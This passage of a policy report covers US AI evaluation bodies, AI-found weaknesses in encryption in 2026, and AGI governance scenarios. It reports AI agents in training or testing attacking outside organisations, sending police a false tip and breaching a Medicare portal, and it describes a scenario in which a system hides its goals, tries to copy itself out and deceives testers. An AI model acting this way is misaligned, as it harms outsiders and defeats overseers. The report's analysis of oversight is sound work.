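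The centre depends on developers' cooperation, and this confidentiality encourages them to share more because they know that the information cannot be used against them. But the text does not make clear whether a developer could block a report that its unreleased model can plan a biological attack. The director is allowed to publish evaluations, but the developer provided the model in confidence. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence that lets developers protect their technical secrets and allows the centre to publish its conclusions.

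The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, which is twice the centre's present budget but about a quarter of AISI's. Congress would have to provide the money separately. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The bill would also let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. Obernolte proposed removing that limit, but withdrew that proposal as well. The section establishing the centre would expire five years after it became law.

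### Who tests first, Washington or London?

In September 2026 the US government asked developers to give new models to American testers before UK AISI receives them. Officials would naturally prefer to learn from their own staff, rather than an ally, what an American company's model can do. They may also want to decide how much of a sensitive result to share.

How much testing time the request would take from AISI depends on how long developers are willing to wait. Suppose a developer allows three weeks for outside tests before a release. If the US centre takes the first two, AISI has one week left. If they worked at the same time, both could have all three. AISI has about eight times the centre's budget, and it was AISI that publicly reported GPT-6 Astra's attacks on targets outside the model's assignment. Cutting AISI's tests short could leave American officials knowing less about American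 models.

The two bodies also check each other's work, as they did with their separate tests of GLM-5.2. H.R. 9363 would allow the centre to share information and exchange staff with similar bodies in other countries, except foreign adversaries, but it does not address who should test first. As a reasonable compromise, American testers could receive a new model a day or two before AISI. The US government would then see the first results without delaying AISI much.

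### When a test reaches the outside world

More access also creates a danger, because a tester who removes a capable model's safeguards may lose control of it. In 2026, some AI agents reached real organisations during training or evaluation. METR found in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. A malicious software package from one of Anthropic's models ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company. Other agents reached an Australian government Medicare portal and US State Department forms.

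TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 such incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of them affected an outsider. The writer estimates that there were over 80, though Mitiga sells protection against attacks and so has an interest in a high count.

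The people affected sometimes waited months for an explanation. One of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing, and nobody detected it for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. A victim who doesn't know that an AI test caused the problem may look for the wrong attacker. If the target had been a foreign military network, its government might have mistaken the intrusion for a deliberate American attack.

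After reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked companies in September for "tremendous self-policing". On 16 October the centre, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. National Law Review explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident the computer system is the target.

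| Stage | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Assess the risk before starting, begin only when its leaders are satisfied with that risk, and have a quick way to stop the agent |
| Detect | Watch both the model and the machines it uses, and test whether an agent could interfere with the monitoring |
| Respond | Stop the agent, pause similar ones and preserve the evidence |
| Recover | Restart only after checking that the controls work and would have caught the incident |
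| Report | Tell everyone affected, meet any legal duty to report, and then share details with the centre and the NSA |

Under the practices, recovery from an incident during training should also avoid reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect next time. For instance, a developer that penalised a model only when a monitor detected its misconduct might teach it to avoid the monitor.

Under the practices, organisations should also report near misses. This could be especially useful because near misses reveal weak controls before anyone is harmed, and companies have little reason to publicise them. A body that collected reports from all the developers could spot a problem that each company had seen only once.

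gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the practices are aimed especially at unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. The centre often tests exactly these models. None of the companies' disclosed cases came from the centre, and its own experience of secure testing helped to shape the practices, according to ExecutiveGov. But if one of its tests did go wrong, the voluntary report would go to the centre itself and the NSA. It should also have to tell someone outside both agencies, such as the Commerce Department's inspector general or the congressional committees that oversee it.

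The TechRadar piece objects that the practices neglect victims because they are written for the organisations running the tests. It also objects that their definition excludes an agent that misbehaves because an attacker has fed it malicious instructions, even though the harm to an outsider may be the same. The first objection is only partly fair, since one of the ten practices is to notify affected parties, including those who were not the final target. But the practices are voluntary, so a victim cannot insist on being notified. Companies may later face legal pressure to follow them. National Law Review expects the practices to become a standard for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires.

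Following the practices will take people and money. AISI's median run of GPT-6 Astra lasted 42.6 hours, so watching all of it would take six eight-hour shifts. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that agent failures could unfold faster than human responders can act. The practices therefore include automatic shutdown as well as human supervision. NIST also plans to revise its general guidance on incidents, and may add a section on AI systems that cause harm without any attack.

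### Conditions for a credible evaluation body

The centre's experience suggests six conditions that a government would have to meet. H.R. 9363 would help with some of them.

| Condition | Fact behind it | Under H.R. 9363 |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to models with their safeguards off | Five developers gave access, all voluntarily | Still voluntary |
| Secure facilities and experts with clearances | The centre relies on the TRAINS agencies for much of its weapons expertise | Allows classified tests and requires consultation with security agencies |
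| Enough money and staff | The budget is about an eighth of AISI's | $20 million a year and up to 15 specially paid experts |
| A director who can survive an unwelcome finding | One director lasted days and the next about three months | A director within three months, but no protection from dismissal |
| A right to publish | Officials halted public assessments in June | The director may publish but need not |
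| Tests that cannot harm outsiders | About half of roughly 30 disclosed incidents reached an outside party | No rule for the centre's own tests |

Money is the easiest of these to provide, but it would not have kept the April director in office or the assessments public. Congress would need to give the director a fixed term and require the centre to publish at least a summary of each evaluation within a set time, explaining any exceptions to the oversight committees.

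The centre should also be able to contain a model before it asks for access. If Congress made early access compulsory now, a staff funded at $10 million a year would receive more unrestricted models than it could safely monitor, and might cause the kind of incident the centre is meant to prevent. Until it has more staff, the centre would do better to test fewer models, starting with those that differ most from the ones it has already examined.

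## AI discoveries in cryptography and the US warnings of December 2026

Governments also learn what models can do when AI companies report their own discoveries. On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in encryption now in use, and it called the result a "significant threat". Later that day it and two other offices issued a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The officials did not reveal what the companies had found.

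### Encryption and its replacements

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Two computers with no earlier contact can agree on a key over the open internet by using a mathematical problem that is easy to set and very hard to solve. Digital signatures, which let a computer check that a website or software update is genuine, rely on similar problems. The most common systems are RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic curve cryptography, which depends on a problem about points on a curve.

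A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, though nobody is known to have built one. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with problems that researchers believe neither quantum nor ordinary computers can solve. NIST published standards for it in 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both depend on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

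Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Cryptographers trust them because skilled people have tried for years to solve them and failed, so a new method can lower that trust without breaking anything.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had helped improve attacks on HAWK, an experimental post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of a standard cipher. No system in use needed changing, but HAWK's developers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

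Anthropic then used unreleased Claude models to study lattices. It shared the results privately with several cryptographers on 16 November and published four papers on 30 November, as Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA "asymptotically" faster than earlier methods, meaning that it is faster once the problems are large enough.

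A method that is faster for large enough problems may not matter in practice. In a hypothetical case, an old method needs 2^n operations for a problem of size n, and a new one needs n^100. At n = 1,024, the new method is faster, with 2^1,000 operations against 2^1,024. At n = 256, it is slower, with 2^800 operations against 2^256.

The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its algorithm was "dramatically slower" than existing methods at real key sizes, and that the company had tried and failed to turn the result into a practical threat. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 independent cryptographers, agreed. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports the panel's estimate that the number of quantum operations needed has at least 302 digits, and a trillionfold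 improvement would still leave at least 290. The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether improvements could ever threaten the standards.

Anthropic also said it had less long-term confidence in structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. The other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices.

Rumours reached the public before the papers did. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that *Nature* speculated on 26 November about a devastating breakthrough. Three days later, an Anthropic engineer posted a link to CIRG's website, which did not yet carry an assessment. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners. Mert Mumtaz,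 who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, called the papers a "nothingburger". He was right about their practical effect, but they are evidence that a model can do original work on problems that specialists have studied closely.

### The statements of 2 December

The NSA addressed its warning mainly to the operators of classified and military networks, telling them to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Under the accompanying guidance, described by Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, operators should find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of which protect websites and cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not claim that anyone had broken those methods. Operators should isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

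The Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA joined the NSA in the second, calmer statement. That night Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle said they "strongly support" the guidance, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that he knew of something that was "a big deal" but could not give all the details.

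The agencies did not confirm any link to Anthropic's lattice papers. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that an unnamed US official told the Wall Street Journal the warning concerned a different discovery. That is plausible, because the NSA still recommends the lattice-based standards and would be unlikely to urge a quick move to algorithms it was worried about.

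Most clues suggest that the discoveries affect elliptic curves. According to HeadTopics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography*, an anonymous source told NBC News that unpublished work by OpenAI and Anthropic had sharply shortened the time attackers would need to break two widely used curves, P-256 and Curve25519. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, reached a similar conclusion from the NSA's guidance, which accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap but tells operators to remove other methods. His inference is weaker than it looks, because none of the methods on the list were approved for national security systems anyway. Prince advised people to assume that RSA was affected too.

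The best outside support comes from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and sound, that it affected other algorithms in current use, and that he saw no immediate danger. It is not publicly known whether British cryptographers checked the mathematics themselves.

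### How both statements could be true

The agencies denied only a threat that was both immediate and widespread, although *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) presents the two statements as a disagreement within the US government. A weakness that attackers need years to exploit would not be immediate but could still be serious, because adversaries, according to the NSA, are "already collecting encrypted information" to read later. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later".

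Mosca's inequality, named after the cryptographer Michele Mosca, shows when it is already too late to protect all the data. This happens when x + y > z, where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to migrate to new encryption, and z is the number of years until the old cipher fails.

Suppose an organisation's data must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes 5 and the cipher will fail in 12. Since 10 + 5 is three more than 12, the organisation should have started migrating three years ago, even though nobody can read its messages today. Data it sends in the next two years is safe, because the need for secrecy will end before the cipher fails, but data it sends in the following three years, before migration is complete, is at risk. For example, a message sent in year 5 has to stay secret until year 15, but an adversary who has kept a copy can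 read it in year 12.

The answer also depends on how long the data must stay secret. If a cipher will be broken in 12 years and replacing it takes five, payment details that matter for three years are safe, because they need protection only until year 8 (3 + 5). Intelligence that must stay secret for 25 years needs protection until year 30 (25 + 5), 18 years after the cipher is broken. The NSA could therefore warn military networks of a significant threat and still join in reassuring the public.

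A mathematical discovery reduces z. If planners expected the cipher to last 20 years and a discovery cut that to 12, the organisation in the first example would go from five years early to three years late. Some of this research is public. In a paper published on 23 November, researchers used AI-assisted optimisation to make a theoretical quantum attack on 2,048-bit RSA more efficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*.

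A forger usually has to break a signature while people still rely on it, so for signatures x is close to zero and migration is late only if y is greater than z. Cloudflare had therefore planned to upgrade encryption first and signatures later. In early December it moved its deadline for finishing both from 2029 to the end of 2027, citing AI-accelerated research. It also began working on them in parallel, apparently because it no longer trusts the old signatures to last.

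### Acting without a precise estimate

No agency has published an estimate of z. The table shows how the amount of data at risk depends on z for the organisation in the example, whose data must stay secret for 10 years. It compares a five-year migration with a faster one and assumes that an adversary intercepts everything.

| Years until the cipher fails | Data exposed if migration takes 5 years | Data exposed if migration takes 3 years |
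|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 years' worth | 7 years' worth |
| 12 | 3 years' worth | 1 year's worth |
| 20 | none | none |

In the first row, the exposed data includes four years' worth that the organisation has already sent and can no longer protect. In each of the first two rows, finishing two years sooner protects two years' worth of data. The organisation should therefore hurry whether the cipher will last 6 years or 12. Hurrying would waste money only if the cipher lasted 15 years or more.

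People who disagree about the threat can therefore agree on migrating to post-quantum cryptography. Someone who expects quantum computers soon has reason to migrate, and so does someone who doubts they will ever work but fears that AI will find a faster attack for ordinary computers. The US government had decided to migrate before the December warning, and the discoveries gave officials a reason to move faster. The government's June rules require agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, with the rest following by 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. If agencies take until the end of 2030 to change key agreement, data that must stay secret for 10 years will be safe only if the old ciphers remain unbroken until the end of 2040.

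Migrating to the new algorithms would be a mistake if they turned out to be weaker than the old ones, and Anthropic's lattice papers bear on that risk. CIRG answers that a quantum computer could break the existing systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs, so delay would leave people worse protected. It also recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme had a 10 percent chance of failing over some period and the failures were independent, the hybrid would have a 1 percent chance. The hybrid's risk could be higher than that, because the same AI models may be searching for weaknesses in both schemes.

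The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the panel also wants engineers to be able to replace a system's algorithms quickly, and that it asks NIST to standardise a wider variety of algorithms. Both measures would help regardless of which algorithm fails next.

The cost is a fair objection. Upgrades can require new hardware, and a report that Kobie cites found that only 27 percent of companies were on course to be ready in time. A specialist quoted by Infosecurity Magazine says attackers very rarely attack the cryptography itself and instead look for mistakes in how people have implemented it. A company with a small security team might prevent more break-ins this year by installing ordinary software updates than by upgrading its cryptography. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, called the warning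 a strategic call to arms and not a tactical emergency, and the public evidence seems to support him. Officials would need a far better estimate of z to justify shutting down every system that uses a suspect curve.

### What outsiders cannot check

The four papers describing a result with no practical effect are public, but the discovery behind the warning is not. There is good reason to withhold it, since the method might help attackers before most organisations had migrated. But outside cryptographers cannot tell whether the discovery shortens the life of a cipher by one year or by twenty. On 30 November, hours before the lattice papers appeared, Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson had asked Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies for a classified briefing.

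AI discoveries in cryptography are slow to check, even for people with access to the work. Claude took about a week to develop the July attack on the weakened cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. Attacks designed for quantum computers are even harder to verify because nobody can run them.

Officials also depend on companies to tell them when a model finds a cryptographic weakness. A benchmark needs questions whose answers someone knows or can check, and no one could have written a question about a weakness that no one suspected. The agencies describe the disclosures as responsible cooperation, but a less cooperative company could have kept its findings secret, and the government might not have noticed.

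The NSA has been using AI to test cryptographic standards for months, according to New York Times reporting that Cornelißen summarises. It keeps the results secret, as it does its cyber benchmark. But the lattice results came from models that Anthropic had not released, so an agency without access to a company's latest models may be some way behind that company.

The same report says that before the public warning, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptographic research. A small, separate team in close contact with the agency would do any further work. Neither the NSA nor the companies have confirmed or denied this. A pause would reduce the risk that someone steals or leaks an attack method. It would also slow the search for weaknesses that defenders need to know about, and it would not bind developers in other countries, whose models trail the American ones by months.

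The companies have a financial interest in the warning. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and benefits from a reputation for powerful models, while Cloudflare sells services that help customers migrate. These interests are a reason to want more evidence, but they do not make the warning false, and two governments support it.

Chris Peikert, a member of CIRG, had proposed a partial remedy on 20 November. He wants AI companies to give academic cryptographers their strongest models, with enough computing time to test them, and to publish the attacks that failed. If companies report only successes, outsiders cannot tell whether an unbroken cipher has survived a serious attack or nobody has tried to break it. Reports of failed attacks would help people decide which ciphers to trust, though they would not prove a cipher safe.

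Researchers who published their failed attacks would still have to decide when to reveal a successful one. Companies usually keep a software flaw secret for the weeks or months it takes to issue an update. But replacing a widely used cipher takes years, and other researchers with similar models might find the same weakness long before the work is finished.

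## Scenarios for governing AGI and the results that would tell them apart

Moving to new encryption makes sense under almost any forecast, but few preparations for AGI do. A government that expects one company to reach AGI well ahead of everyone else might want to control that company. If it expects dozens of countries to have AGI within a year, controlling one company would achieve little. Researchers and officials have published several sets of scenarios to help governments think about such choices. Evaluations could help show which scenario the world is moving towards, as long as the scenarios differ in something a test can measure.

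### How planners built the scenarios

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes eight futures. They differ in how centralised development is (whether one actor leads or several race closely) and in the geopolitical outcome.

| | United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
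| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues drafted the scenarios from published research and industry statements, then revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They drew on assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which planners list the assumptions behind a plan and choose signposts that would show if one were failing. An evaluation result can serve as a signpost. They chose futures for their impact rather than their probability. They acknowledge that the scenarios may neglect other influences because most of the interviewees were AI experts. They also acknowledge that the two variables affect each other. Export controls on chips, for example, are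 a geopolitical decision that can also centralise development.

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, held a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota used three variables: how fast capabilities grow (five rates), whether people can control the systems (yes or no), and whether many developers, a few or only one work at the frontier. They kept five of the 30 combinations, favouring extreme futures because they considered them more challenging and more neglected. They left out AGI as a separate stage because they expect that developers who reach it could get to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, almost at once by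 running many fast copies.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios from 2023. For the original set, more than 70 experts helped the office identify five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations. The office removed the implausible ones, and experts voted for five of the remaining 13. The 2026 version separates job losses from adoption, which makes six uncertainties, and scores each from 1 to 5.

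| Scenario | Capability | Breadth of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than today's. The scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, so that departments can test their own policies against them.

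### A treaty, a precipice and a take-off

In The Corked Bottle, an accident such as serious damage to critical infrastructure frightens governments into a treaty. Its members restrict AGI development and let international monitors into their data centres. The United States and China both sign and cheat, although the treaty still slows them down. Because verification is patchy, each country watches the other for indirect signs of a violation, such as a scientific breakthrough or unusual economic growth. Both also explore military uses of AGI but struggle to develop adequate safety tests. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI remains so difficult or expensive to build that only a few actors can do it, because monitors would otherwise have far too many places to watch.

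CIGI's Precarious Precipice describes a world in 2030 that might be one discovery away from AGI. In fields such as coding, AI completes tasks that take an expert several hours or days. Experts disagree about whether progress is slowing or accelerating. A country falls behind its rivals if it adopts too little AI, but adopting too much makes its critical systems fragile and may gradually reduce human control over decisions. No country can easily keep adoption at a safe level unless its competitors do the same.

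One feature of CIGI's scenario seems to have arrived early. According to reporting on METR's results, by autumn 2026 the best models succeeded at least half the time on software tasks that take a person about a working week. But the scenario also includes millions of humanoid robots in factories and specialised work. A planner who tracked only time horizons might wrongly conclude that the whole scenario had arrived.

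Take-Off, the most extreme of the British scenarios, begins in 2029, when the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all mental work. AI that does AI research has greatly accelerated progress. The leading American companies have merged into a public-private partnership, and the US government has exclusive early access to its best models. The other Five Eyes countries get limited access several months later, and the public several months after that. China is close behind and has nationalised its AI industry.

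In one scenario, the leading system has acquired hidden goals during training and controls critical infrastructure. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, and nobody can verify its reasoning, but incidents look isolated and fixes seem to work. Officials who fear losing their lead over China dismiss the warnings. Testers would probably report reassuring results for some time, because the system is good at deceiving them.

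### Five security problems as a check

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND have identified five hard problems that AGI could pose for national security. Their list is a useful check on these sets of scenarios because they did not design it for any of them.

| Problem | Pavel and colleagues | Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Government Office for Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sudden, decisive weapon | Cold War 2 has new autonomous weapons, but the rivals stay roughly equal | Precarious Precipice: AI might find hidden nuclear forces | Take-Off: a small lead could leave a rival defenceless against cyberattack |
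| A broad shift in national power | The main subject of the set | Precarious Precipice: fast adopters overtake slow ones | Transformation Economy: two US companies dominate |
| Non-experts able to make weapons of mass destruction | The Wild Frontier, though mainly through cyberattacks and accidents | AI Stall: AI helps bioterrorists | Open Frontier: attackers could exploit open models' scientific skills |
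| AI systems that act on their own | The Wild Frontier: poorly controlled systems cause disasters | Rogue ASI: a superintelligence escapes control | Take-Off: the leading system conceals its goals |
| Instability during the race to AGI | Cold War 2 | Hypercompetition: rival superintelligences risk war | Take-Off: an arms race as tense as the Cold War |

Each set touches on all five, but laboratory tests can address only some of them directly. Uplift trials can measure how much a model helps non-experts, and tests for scheming can look for covert aims. An evaluation might reveal a decisive cyber capability, but benchmarks can't be written for weapons no one has imagined. Instability depends on how governments react to one another, which simulated crises can explore but a test of the model alone cannot measure.

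### Six ways to govern AGI

These scenarios and current policy suggest six broad paths. Governments could combine some of them, for instance by requiring tests at home while negotiating with China. The last two columns of the table list results that would make each path more or less likely to come about or to work.

| Path | What evaluations would be for | Who must trust them | Result in its favour | Result against it |
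|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued voluntary testing | Warning developers and defenders | Developers, governments and the public | Developers fix the dangers that testers find before release | A developer releases a model despite a serious finding |
| Binding national or EU testing | Deciding whether developers have met their legal duties | Regulators, developers and courts | Separate laboratories get the same result | Small changes in the set-up reverse the result |
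| State-led AGI project | Deciding when a model is safe to use | Political leaders and the legislature | Models find software flaws much better than they fix them | Outside developers match the project's models within months |
| Allied partnership | Setting common conditions for access | Every member government | Members' testers agree after testing separately | Members' testers cannot resolve a disagreement |
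| US–China agreement with verification | Showing shared dangers and checking declared models | Both governments | Both countries' best models evade control in tests | Developers can train dangerous models on little computing power |
| Wide diffusion through open-weight models | Telling defenders what attackers can now do | Anyone who defends a computer system | Open models stay a few months behind and run cheaply | The lag grows to 18 months or more |

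The United States currently relies mainly on voluntary testing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, board committees and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press, but no court can enforce it. The companies promised to hire the auditors by the end of December. Doing so would be weak evidence that the Accord works, because an auditor who sees little and cannot publish may change nothing. A company postponing a profitable release because its auditor objected would be much stronger evidence.

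Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers solve the access problem that limits the US evaluation centre, but the tests must be more reliable. A score that varies with the prompt may still help a developer find a fault, but a company facing a large fine will challenge it. The Act also excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European test could lead to restrictions on a commercial model without showing whether an army should use it.

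The balance between attack and defence matters more for a state-led project than a model's general ability. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding software flaws than at fixing them, so the US government decides to control its development directly. In Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, defence keeps pace with attack, and the United States and its allies can deploy AI widely. Testing whether models can find, exploit and repair the same flaws would help show which assumption is closer to the truth. These tests would not settle the question, because an organisation can take months to install a repair that a model writes in minutes.

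A state-led project would also need someone to check its testers. Cass-Beggs and da Mota warn that a small faction in a company or government could use a superintelligence it controlled to dominate everyone else. Testers who worked for that faction would offer little protection. A legislature would need its own testers, with access to the project's models and the right to report what they found.

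An allied partnership would have more than one group of testers from the start, but the members might not get equal access. The United States already wants to test new models before Britain does, and in Take-Off the other Five Eyes countries wait months for limited access. Partners can hardly check an American safety claim if they receive the model after everyone has begun to rely on it. They have some influence because the United States cannot deny rivals advanced chips without its allies' help, as Pavel and colleagues point out. Governments could make joint testing part of any agreement on chip controls.

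AGI could spread widely without any government choosing it. In The Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap, export controls fail, and someone publishes or steals the best models. In Open Frontier, open models are nearly as good as closed ones, whereas in Transformation Economy they are about 18 months behind. Present estimates put the lag at well under a year, which is closer to Open Frontier. Evaluators could track the lag over several years if they kept their method the same. They would also need to record the cost of running the models, because access is still restricted if a model is free but only governments can afford the computers to run it.

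### What a US–China agreement would need

The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). In September the US government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. The incident channel could let one country explain that an AI attack was an accident before the other retaliated, though these steps fall well short of inspections or limits on models.

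A stronger agreement would have to overcome the incentive to race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyses the race with game theory and suggests that shared risks, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, could create the conditions for cooperation. A simpler game with invented numbers shows how shared risks could do this.

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race for AGI or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 3 points, and if both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Racing gains a country 2 points whatever its rival does, so both race, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. Now suppose each racing country also causes d points of expected damage to both countries, through accidents or misuse. Racing then gains a country 2 − d points, so both hold back if d is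 greater than 2.

Evaluations could help governments estimate d. If each country's testers found that their own best models evaded control, both governments might raise their estimates. But a government that puts d at 1 will race even if its rival puts it at 3, so the evidence must convince both. Each would probably trust its own testers more than the other's, which is a reason to share methods even if they keep the models secret.

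If both governments put d at 1, an agreement could still work if inspectors were likely enough to catch cheats. Suppose a country that cheats has a probability q of being caught and loses 4 points if it is. Cheating then gains it 2 − 1 − 4q points, which is negative if q is greater than one in four. Inspectors could not reach that detection rate by testing only the models that countries declared, because a cheat would hide its best one. They would also have to monitor chips and data centres, which would be practical only if training dangerous models continued to require large numbers of chips.

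Politics could also make an honest evaluation dangerous to share. CNAS advises the United States to track key performance thresholds and open diplomatic channels with China. It also recommends rehearsing an American intervention against a Chinese AGI project and preparing to steal the technology if China succeeds first. Each recommendation may make sense alone, but together they give Chinese officials a reason to conceal a result showing that China is close to AGI, since American officials might respond with sabotage instead of talks.

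Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating AGI development could improve strategic stability. Two governments could therefore accept the same evidence of rapid progress and still disagree about whether to slow it.

### How far capability separates the scenarios

The British scores allow a rough estimate of how much a capability test could help planners tell the scenarios apart. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, while Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3, so a perfect measurement would sort the five scenarios into three groups. If all five were equally likely, which the Government Office for Science does not claim, a random guess would be right 20 percent of the time. Knowing the capability score would raise that to 60 percent.

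The same exercise gives the same figures for CIGI's five scenarios, because three of them have superintelligence. A reliable test of whether people could control the systems would separate Rogue ASI from the other two superintelligence scenarios and raise the figure to 80 percent. For the RAND set, a test of whether AGI existed would raise the figure only from 12.5 to 25 percent. Six of the eight futures have AGI and differ in who has it and who benefits.

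In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can complete tasks that take an experienced person a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, allies agree on safety standards, people remain involved in most decisions, and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, and unemployment reaches recession levels. These differences come from laws, markets and alliances rather than AI capability, so a planner would learn more about them from trade negotiations and employment figures than from a benchmark.

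Timing is another difficulty. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows only after 2028, while the decisive advances in Transformation Economy and Take-Off come from 2029. Rapidly rising scores in 2027 would fit all five British scenarios. Officials who had to commit to a data centre or a weapons programme that year would be deciding before results could distinguish the scenarios.

A country that had AGI would still need to turn it into power. CNAS argues that AGI could add to a country's wealth or military strength only if it performed valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and that attempts to use it this way might sometimes fail. It also warns that AGI may not arrive suddenly or observably. In that case, a plan that takes effect only when a test detects AGI might never be triggered.

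An indicator is useful to the extent that it is more likely in one scenario than in another. Suppose officials think it equally likely that open models will keep up with closed ones or fall far behind. If a lag of less than six months in 2028 is four times as likely in the scenario where open models keep up, observing it raises the probability of that scenario from 50 to 80 percent.

A model that hides its goals, as in Take-Off, might pass a safety test almost as often as a safe one, so a pass could be much weaker evidence of safety.

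A good argument for relying on evaluations is that AI capabilities still limit which plans are sensible. A treaty that depends on monitoring large data centres will fail if a small company can train a dangerous model. A state monopoly is pointless if open models catch up in a few months. Evaluators can measure much of this without knowing what any government intends.

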